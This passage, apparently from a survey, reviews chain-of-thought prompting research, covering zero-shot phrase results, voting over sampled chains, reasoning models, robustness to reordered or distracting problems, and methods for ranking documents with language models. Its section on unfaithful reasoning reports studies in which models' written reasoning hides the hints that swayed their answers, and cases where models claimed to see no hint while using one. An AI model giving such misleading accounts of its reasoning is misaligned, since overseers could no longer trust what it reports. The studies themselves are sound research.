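| SingleEq | 74.6 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AddSub | 72.2 | 77.0 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
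| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense, yes or no) | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 33.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 29.7 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Last Letters | 0.2 | – | 57.6 | – |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |

The gains were largest on problems that take several steps. With the form of the answer specified, the MultiArith score more than quadrupled, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and the GSM8K score nearly did, going from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompting the model to reason step by step made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, which contain easier problems.

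Some of the direct scores are misleading. Coin Flip has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but the model scored only 12.8% when the prompt specified "Yes or No", probably because it often wrote something the script could not read as a yes or a no. With the plain phrase it scored 53.8%. Measured against that higher score, reasoning added 34 points instead of 79. On StrategyQA, reasoning raised the score by 42 points with one phrase but lowered it by 2 with the other. The headline results on MultiArith and GSM8K depend much less on the phrase, which changed the direct scores by no more than 5 points.

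Worked examples that showed the reasoning still outperformed the single-sentence prompt. With eight of them, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. With two, it scored 41.3% on GSM8K, barely more than with the sentence. The sentence outperformed eight examples that showed only the answers, which gave 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K.

The examples also had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model worked examples from CommonsenseQA, it solved 27.0% of the MultiArith problems, far fewer than with the sentence alone. One problem asks how many points a group earns for recycling 16 pounds of paper at one point per 4 pounds. The model replied 3, with no calculation. The same examples did less harm on AQUA-RAT, where the model scored 31.9%. AQUA-RAT is multiple choice, like CommonsenseQA, so the examples at least showed the right form of answer.

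### The wording of the phrase

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 prompt phrases on MultiArith, using text-davinci-002. Nine encouraged reasoning, four were misleading, and three had nothing to do with the problem. Scores ranged from 9.3% to 78.7%. The table shows some of them.

| Phrase | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
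| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| *No phrase* | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning at least doubled the score, and none of the others raised it by more than about a point. The benefit therefore came from the reasoning that the phrases prompted rather than from simply adding text.

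The differences among the encouraging phrases are harder to interpret. "Let's think" scored 21 points less than "Let's think step by step", while "First," did almost as well as the best phrase, which would have been hard to predict from its meaning. A user who picked a sensible phrase without testing it might have got 56% or 72%. Kojima and colleagues compared the phrases on one dataset and one model, and their most striking result came from the same dataset. They left open how to find good phrases automatically. However, they used the winning phrase unchanged on the 11 other datasets, so its success did not depend on adjusting it to each task.

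### Errors and limits

The method did not help with commonsense questions, and on CommonsenseQA it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. To see why, Kojima and colleagues read 50 answers that the script had marked right and 50 it had marked wrong. They attributed 62% of the wrong answers to mistakes of common sense and 28% to mistakes of logic. In many of these cases the reasoning was sensible. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house", but the answer key listed "child's room".

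Sometimes the model gave more than one option. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it listed exercise, diet and sleep and then gave three of the five options, B, C and D. The script took the first letter, B, which happened to be correct. Of the 50 answers marked right, 22% rested on faulty reasoning, often of this kind, so the score of 64.6% includes some lucky answers.

On MultiArith the reasoning behind right answers was nearly always sound, but the model sometimes reached the right answer and then kept going. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding a ferris wheel. The model correctly worked out that the ride cost 81 dollars, then subtracted that from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36. Needless steps accounted for 10% of the wrong answers the team read. With worked examples the figure was 2.4%, perhaps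 because the examples show the model where to stop. However, calculation errors made up 26% of the wrong answers with worked examples, compared with 8% without them.

Adding the sentence could also make the model fail problems it would otherwise have solved. On GSM8K, PaLM solved 35.3% of the problems only with the sentence and 4.8% only without it. It solved 7.7% both ways and failed on the remaining 52.1%. The sentence occasionally caused PaLM to produce only blank lines, so some of the losses had nothing to do with reasoning.

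Small models gained almost nothing from the sentence. On GSM8K, PaLM's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 2.4% with 8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 10.5% with 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% with 540 billion. On MultiArith, the three smaller versions of the original GPT-3 stayed below 3%, while the largest rose from 3.3% to 19.0%, which shows that a model could benefit from the sentence without instruction tuning. The 11-billion-parameter T0, despite its instruction tuning, rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%.

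Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern with worked examples, which helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that chain of thought helped substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. It also found that chain of thought made almost no difference on MMLU's exam questions unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Reasoning can also make performance worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they think in words. On one of these tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason, scored 36.3% lower than GPT-4o did when it answered directly.

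According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model size needed for chain of thought is shrinking as developers fine-tune models for it. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, discussed below, scores 81% on GSM8K with the phrase, almost twice the score of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

### Voting among several chains

Greedy decoding commits the model to a single line of reasoning, and one slip ruins the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many lines of reasoning instead and taking a vote. The program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the reasoning differs from run to run. If the runs end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the final answer is the most common one:

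$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The idea is that correct solutions, however they proceed, arrive at the same number, while mistakes tend to scatter.

Wang and colleagues prompted models with worked examples, sampled 40 solutions per question, and chose the final answer by vote. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weaker models gained less, with the 20-billion-parameter UL2 rising only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its reasoning did no better than a simple count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions.

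Voting over sampled chains works well with the zero-shot phrase. When Kojima and colleagues sampled 40 chains from PaLM without any examples, its GSM8K score rose from 43.0% to 70.1%. With voting, the advantage of worked examples shrank from about 14 points to 4. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the phrase alone had left PaLM's score unchanged at 63.1%, but voting raised it to 80.5%. PaLM's reasoning on these problems must have led to the right answer more often than a single greedy run suggested.

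However, voting takes 40 times as much computation, and it only works if the answers come from a fixed set, so that the program can check whether two of them agree. This is easy with numbers or multiple-choice letters but not with essays.

### Models trained to reason

Within a few years, developers were training models to reason step by step without being told to. *To CoT or not to CoT?* observed in 2024 that chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out their reasoning by default when given a suitable problem. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to produce long internal reasoning before responding, which led to large gains in mathematics and coding. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which brought the approach to models with published weights.

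R1's rewards favoured responses that put the thinking between two markers, according to *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025). *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that users can read R1's chain of thought but not o1's.

A few-shot prompt can only show a model how to lay out its reasoning, whereas training can reward whole solutions that work. Models trained this way write much longer chains of reasoning than the few sentences text-davinci-002 wrote about Megan's candy, and the chains often include checks and second attempts. They also take longer to generate. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds for the first word of an answer.

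Some of that effort may be unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt that made such models skip the thinking stage. When the models could make several attempts at each problem, they were at least as likely to get one right as they were with thinking, and they used far fewer tokens. A user still has to find the right attempt, which is easy only when there is a way to check it.

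### Whether the phrase still helps

OpenAI advises users of its reasoning models to leave out the instruction to reason step by step. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that, according to the company, these models already have chain-of-thought prompting "baked-in". A guide to AI in legal practice from the CAUL OER Collective quotes OpenAI as saying that the instruction can sometimes hinder them.

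Test results are more mixed. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Mathstral is tuned for mathematics, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general models. Qwen2.5 is better at reasoning than Llama 3.1. The last column shows the best score with 1 to 16 worked examples from GSM8K's training set.

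| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The phrase added 14 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the other models, which mostly wrote out their reasoning without it. Llama sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it first gave the wrong answer, 16 litres, then calculated the correct 15, but reasoned back to 16. Placing the reasoning after the answer had also brought no benefit in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

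Worked examples also did worse than the phrase in all three models, reversing the order found in 2022. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that examples distract a capable model by making it imitate someone else's style and format. With examples, Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower than it did even with the bare problem. Qwen's loss depended heavily on how the researchers read its answers. With four examples, a script that looked for GSM8K's own answer marker counted 52.8% as correct, but the figure was 87.6% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final number.

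Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar problem in widely used testing software. It took the last number in a response as the answer, although the prompt had told the model to put the answer in a box. This lowered zero-shot scores and made worked examples look useful, because the examples showed the models a format that the software could read. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, examples no longer helped recent models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, so these models seem to have largely ignored the examples' content. Older models such as LLaMA-2 7B still benefited from examples. All these prompts told the models to reason step by step, so the experiment doesn't show whether recent models still needed that instruction.

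Neither study tested models trained by reinforcement learning to think at length, or smaller models trained to imitate them. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven openly available reasoning models, including five small ones that DeepSeek derived from R1. Across six sets of maths problems, the phrase raised 28 of the 42 scores, lowered 7 and left 7 unchanged. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 82.7% to 92.0% on GSM8K and from 42.3% to 75.6% on the harder MATH set. But on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the phrase cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 36.7% to 3.3%.

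In many cases, the phrase probably did what it was originally used for, which was to make a model reason when it would otherwise have answered almost at once. When the prompt contained only the problem, the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, even though they were trained to reason at length. The gains appear to contradict OpenAI's advice, but they are weak evidence about larger models that reason reliably without being told to.

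The same difficulty affects most attempts to measure what chain of thought adds. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. Telling a model to show no working is not enough, since 29 open-weight models given that instruction still answered at length a third of the time.

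Ariel and colleagues measured the gain from chain of thought against two baselines, one in which they asked the model to answer without reasoning and one in which they forced it to answer immediately. The most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial one with its reasoning mode switched off, gained 2.7 points over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. The choice of baseline also changed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. The comparison is even harder for the leading models of late 2026, because their developers no longer let users switch the reasoning off.

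## Where zero-shot reasoning broke: premise order, distractors and altered problems

Models scored higher when they wrote out their steps, but this did not show that they worked out their answers from the content of the problems. They might instead have matched the wording to similar problems in their training data and reproduced the usual steps. From 2023 onwards, researchers tried to tell the two apart by altering problems in ways that should make no difference to a model that works from the content, such as listing the premises in another order or adding an irrelevant sentence. If a model's accuracy falls on the altered problems, something other than the content is affecting its answers.

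A drop in accuracy on altered problems does not necessarily show that a model cannot reason. The alteration may change the meaning of the problem or make the arithmetic harder, and a small drop may be due to chance. People who can reason also make more mistakes on awkwardly worded problems.

Average accuracy can also hide changes, since a model may solve some problems only in the original wording and others only in the new one. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore look at pairs of equivalent problems. If $R$ is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, $D$ the share in which it gets both wrong, and $U$ the share in which it gets only one right, then

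$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \tfrac{U}{2}.$$

In one test, researchers wrote two versions of a description of the order of 1,024 people in a line and asked whether one person was in front of another. GPT-4.1's mean accuracy was 73.1%, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs. In nearly a third of pairs, it answered only one version correctly.

### Shuffled premises

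In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic puzzles with made-up words. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The model has to prove a conclusion, for example that Alice is wozz. The order of the rules doesn't affect what follows from them. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

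The team used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each order matched the order in which the proof uses the rules, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs on puzzles that needed 12 rules and contained no others.

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
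| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the list departed from that order. GPT-4-turbo did better with a complete reversal than with a partial shuffle, perhaps because a reversed list suits working backwards from the conclusion. Adding rules that the proof did not need increased the effect of order.

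The errors suggest that order mattered because the models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule required a fact they had not yet proved, they often made it up. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules followed the order of the proof and in 30.0% when they were reversed, which is fairly strong evidence that the order of the text influenced its deductions.

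Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the team sped up the work with a program that tried different orders until a model failed. They could then adopt that order if it left the correct answer unchanged.

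People might also get some of the reordered problems wrong. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem mentions only at the end that he lost ten bills on the way home. The loss came first, so he ends up with 240 bills. All four models got this wrong, and the response that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the ten bills at the end, giving 290.

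According to the psychological studies that Chen and colleagues cite, people also prefer premises in the order of the proof, but the order makes no drastic difference to them on simple if-then deductions. It affects them more on other problems. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions that tempt people into fallacies, and found that reversing the premises made most of the models significantly less likely to commit them, much as it does with people. Sensitivity to order is therefore a defect, but it does not show that a model isn't reasoning.

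Newer models seem less sensitive to premise order, although the tests differ somewhat. When Jiang and Zhai reshuffled their statements about the line of people, the accuracy of the GPT models changed by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. But the original statements were already in random order, so the comparison does not show whether the models would have done better with an orderly list. The questions also allowed a shortcut, because they were about the two people at the ends of the line, and a single statement about either of them is enough to give the answer.

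With more reasoning, the problem almost disappeared for lines of up to 1,024 people, where GPT-5.4 at medium or high effort was nearly perfect on both wordings. For 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the equivalent one. These prompts also differed from the shorter ones in other ways, so length may not be the cause of the drop.

Smaller reasoning models are still sensitive to premise order. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested four open models on whether a set of logical conditions could all hold at once. The order of the conditions significantly affected performance on every type of problem. Shuffling them improved performance on one type, apparently because it broke up groups of conditions that had misled the models.

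### Irrelevant sentences

A year before the work on premise order, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could ignore information they did not need (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*). They used templates to make many versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's, which does not change the answer of 24.

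The table gives results for code-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family. The last column shows the percentage of problems that the model solved in every version. The rows with voting use 20 sampled solutions per problem.

| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, with voting | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
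| One worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, with voting | 96.0 | 88.1 | 30.0 |

The last column makes the models look less reliable than they were, because each problem had about 40 versions in the test. A model with an independent 97% chance of solving each version would solve all of them for only about 30% of problems. The scores on the original problems are also somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so some of the drop would probably have occurred with any change to the text.

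Some added sentences lowered accuracy more than others, and chance cannot explain the difference. With one worked example, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was not. Sentences that mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than those about strangers.

The model sometimes misused the irrelevant number, but the added sentence could also lead to a wrong answer when the model didn't use that number. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After Shi and colleagues added that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. This calculation doesn't use the ten months, but it also leaves out the fact that each bar lasts two months.

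Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% with the worked example, but only from 29.0% to 30.5% with the zero-shot phrase. Voting helped much more than this instruction. In 99.7% of cases, at least one of the 20 solutions sampled with a worked example was correct, so the model could usually ignore the irrelevant sentence but did not do so reliably. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

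### Changed names and numbers

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. New numbers change the answer but not the steps for reaching it, so a model that has understood the method should do equally well on every set. The team tested 25 models with eight worked examples in each prompt. The results are therefore not strictly zero-shot, but they became central to the debate about whether language models reason.

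The table shows the percentage of correct answers from some of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

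Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

The third column of scores supports this only weakly. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longer version adds a third price after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Those additions make the problem harder for anyone, so we should expect a lower score.

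The drop from new names and numbers is also less secure than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised that scores varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points in the case of Gemma2-9B. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that a model which makes occasional slips will vary by about this much. If it has a probability $p$ of solving each of $N$ questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is

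$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a model that solves 80% of problems, the standard deviation of its score on a set of 100 questions is 4 points. Across 50 such sets, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points.

Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's score on the original questions with its average on the new ones. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models, while three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. Across model families, they found weak evidence of an overall decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant differences for most of the models they tested this way, but their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but maintained that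 extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper.

Even a real decline could come from arithmetic errors. One question originally involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points even if the model always chose the right steps. Its accuracy across all the templates fell by 5.9 points.

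Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using an analysis that allowed for some templates being harder than others. The change was significant for only eight models. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and when the analysis also accounted for this, the change remained significant for only four. They concluded that the models failed for different reasons. For two of the eight, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested for all of them.

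Even in 2024, new names and numbers had hardly any effect on GPT-4o and o1-mini, but a change of vocabulary can still affect more recent models. When Jiang and Zhai described their line of people with "left of" and "right of" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original form of the description fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, and the researchers did not report a comparable test of GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

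### The smaller kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, every model did much worse when a question included an extra clause that should not affect the answer. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all the drops were statistically significant. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

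In many cases, though, it may be reasonable to assume that a detail matters because the question mentions it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection. Since Apple had not released its questions, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones in the same style, and had GPT-5.5 remove any whose added clause could plausibly affect the answer. In one rejected question, a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point shots to two-pointers. In one that was kept, the added clause mentioned a discount for orders larger than the one in the question.

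Only 117 questions remained after filtering. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops similar to those in Apple's study. On the filtered set, they lost at most 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was already available in 2024, so the drops shrank because questions were removed, not because the models had improved.

The drops were still not significant when Opus 4.6 did the filtering and kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, which makes it less likely that the first result came only from keeping the easiest questions. Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of Apple's result, but it cannot explain all of it. In another of Apple's published examples, Liam is buying school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, although the question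 clearly gives the current prices.

Other studies have continued to find that distractors cause errors, at least in smaller models and in languages other than English:

| Study | Models | Effect of distractors |
|---|---|---|
| *BanglaMATH* (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on school problems in Bangla | Accuracy fell by about 20% with two irrelevant details |
| *DAGGER* (2026) | Reasoning models, on maths problems in Bangla | Accuracy fell by 14.2 to 19.9 points |
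| *DAGGER* | Qwen2.5-3B with worked examples, on one of the same problem sets | Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% |

The reasoning models in *DAGGER* coped better than ordinary models but used about five times as many tokens. It is unclear whether the models would lose as much accuracy on the same problems in English.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic problems with related but irrelevant information added. Attention determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next token, and it was much more focused on the distractors when the model's answer was wrong. This fits the idea that the irrelevant text misleads the model, although the extra attention could also result from reasoning that had already gone wrong.

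Training can make models less vulnerable to distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated maths problems in which they controlled the number and position of distractors. The distractors affected the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Models trained on problems with strong distractors did better, including on problems unlike those in their training.

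### Reasons that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions the details that change its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, with the options in the examples ordered so that the correct one was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. The models gave plausible arguments for (A) based on the question itself, without mentioning the pattern.

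In other prompts, Turpin and colleagues suggested a particular answer, and again the models' explanations left out the influence. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. It also cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks, so there was little reason to expect scale alone to solve the problem.

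Models trained to reason at length also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may be different for models from late 2026.

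How serious it is for a model to leave out a hint depends on what one expects from written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe others correctly, as people's explanations often do. The hint tests detect this omission, but they do not show that the steps a model writes play no part in its answer. For instance, a model usually has to write down intermediate results to get the answer right when its arithmetic depends on them.

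That defence covers omissions but not false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they could see no hints in the question, even though their answers showed they were using one.

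## Three ways to make a language model rank documents

While some researchers tested whether language models could solve problems without examples, others had the same models rank search results, using three main methods. In pointwise ranking, the model reads one document at a time and scores it. In pairwise ranking, it reads two documents and picks the more relevant one. In listwise ranking, it reads many documents and writes out the whole order. The method can matter as much as the model. Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored from 59 to 73 on the same candidates, depending on how researchers asked.

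Those scores are nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 test. Most of the experiments use this test and start from BM25's top 100 passages.

### Scoring one document at a time

In pointwise ranking, as in monoBERT, the model scores each candidate in a separate run, and the candidates are then sorted by score. Researchers have used two methods to derive this score from a language model's output probabilities without training a classifier.

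One is to ask a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains a passage and the query, and asks whether the passage answers the query. The score of passage $i$ is then

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 + p(\text{Yes}) & \text{if the model answers Yes,} \\ 1 - p(\text{No}) & \text{if it answers No,} \end{cases}$$

where $p(\text{Yes})$ and $p(\text{No})$ are the probabilities the model gives to those words. A passage that gets a "Yes" with probability 0.7 scores 1.7, and one that gets a "No" with probability 0.8 scores 0.2. Every "Yes" therefore ranks above every "No".

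The other way turns the task around and measures how well the passage predicts the query. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, gave the model a passage and the instruction "Please write a question based on this passage". They did not let it write a question. Instead, they calculated how probable the model found the question the user had actually asked. For a query $q$ of $|q|$ tokens and a passage $z_i$, the score is the average log-probability of the query's tokens:

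$$s_i = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t} \log p(q_t \mid q_{<t}, z_i).$$

The justification is Bayes' rule. A search engine should sort passages by $p(z_i \mid q)$, the probability that a passage is the right one given the query, and

$$\log p(z_i \mid q) = \log p(q \mid z_i) + \log p(z_i) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every passage. Sachan and colleagues assumed that all candidates were equally likely before anyone had seen the query. The term $\log p(z_i)$ is then also constant, which leaves $\log p(q \mid z_i)$ to decide the order. Dividing by $|q|$ changes nothing, since every passage faces the same query.

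The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 reranked 1,000 passages per question by the probability of the question given each passage. On average across four sets of questions, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 68.2% with BM25 to 79.5% after reranking. DPR, a retriever trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, reached 73.3%. Instruction tuning helped, although the tuning tasks had little to do with search. On one set of questions, T0 ranked a passage with the answer first 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the untuned model it was built on. Ranking by the probability of the passage given the question gave worse results than not reranking at all.

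One weakness of scores based on "Yes" and "No" is that they depend on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its scores match the actual probability of relevance. For example, about 80% of the passages it scores at 0.8 should be relevant. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, write the condition as $s_n \approx P(y_n = 1 \mid q, d_n)$, where $y_n$ is 1 if document $d_n$ is relevant to the query $q$. Pointwise ranking needs approximate calibration because the program compares scores that come from separate prompts. If a model gives 0.7 to an excellent passage in dry technical prose and 0.9 to a mediocre one that repeats the words of the query, the mediocre passage ranks higher, and the model never compares the two.

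Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* that calibration across prompts is very difficult to achieve and that ranking shouldn't require it, since only the relative order matters. A model that exaggerated all its probabilities in the same way would still rank passages correctly, but errors that differ from one passage to the next can change the order.

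In experiments with Flan-UL2, yes-or-no scoring reached 64.6 on TREC 2019, and query likelihood reached 59.0. On seven test sets from BEIR, a collection of search tasks in different fields, both methods averaged about 45, the same as BM25 without reranking.

Better calibration seems to make pointwise ranking competitive. *RankSteer* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to correct its pointwise scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 46.0 across eight test sets while reading only one document at a time. Pairwise ranking with the same model averaged 47.0, and listwise ranking averaged 48.3.

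Using a finer scale than "Yes" or "No" can also help, though not reliably. Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade passages from 0 ("nothing to do with the query") to 3 (the exact answer). On TREC 2019, it scored 74.8 with grades and 73.1 with "Yes" and "No". Across all 14 of their test sets, grades did better on nine, worse on four and the same on one.

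Both formulas require the probabilities of individual tokens, which OpenAI's chat interface did not provide in 2023. Anyone who wanted to rank documents with ChatGPT or GPT-4 therefore had to work with the text the model wrote.

### Writing out the whole order

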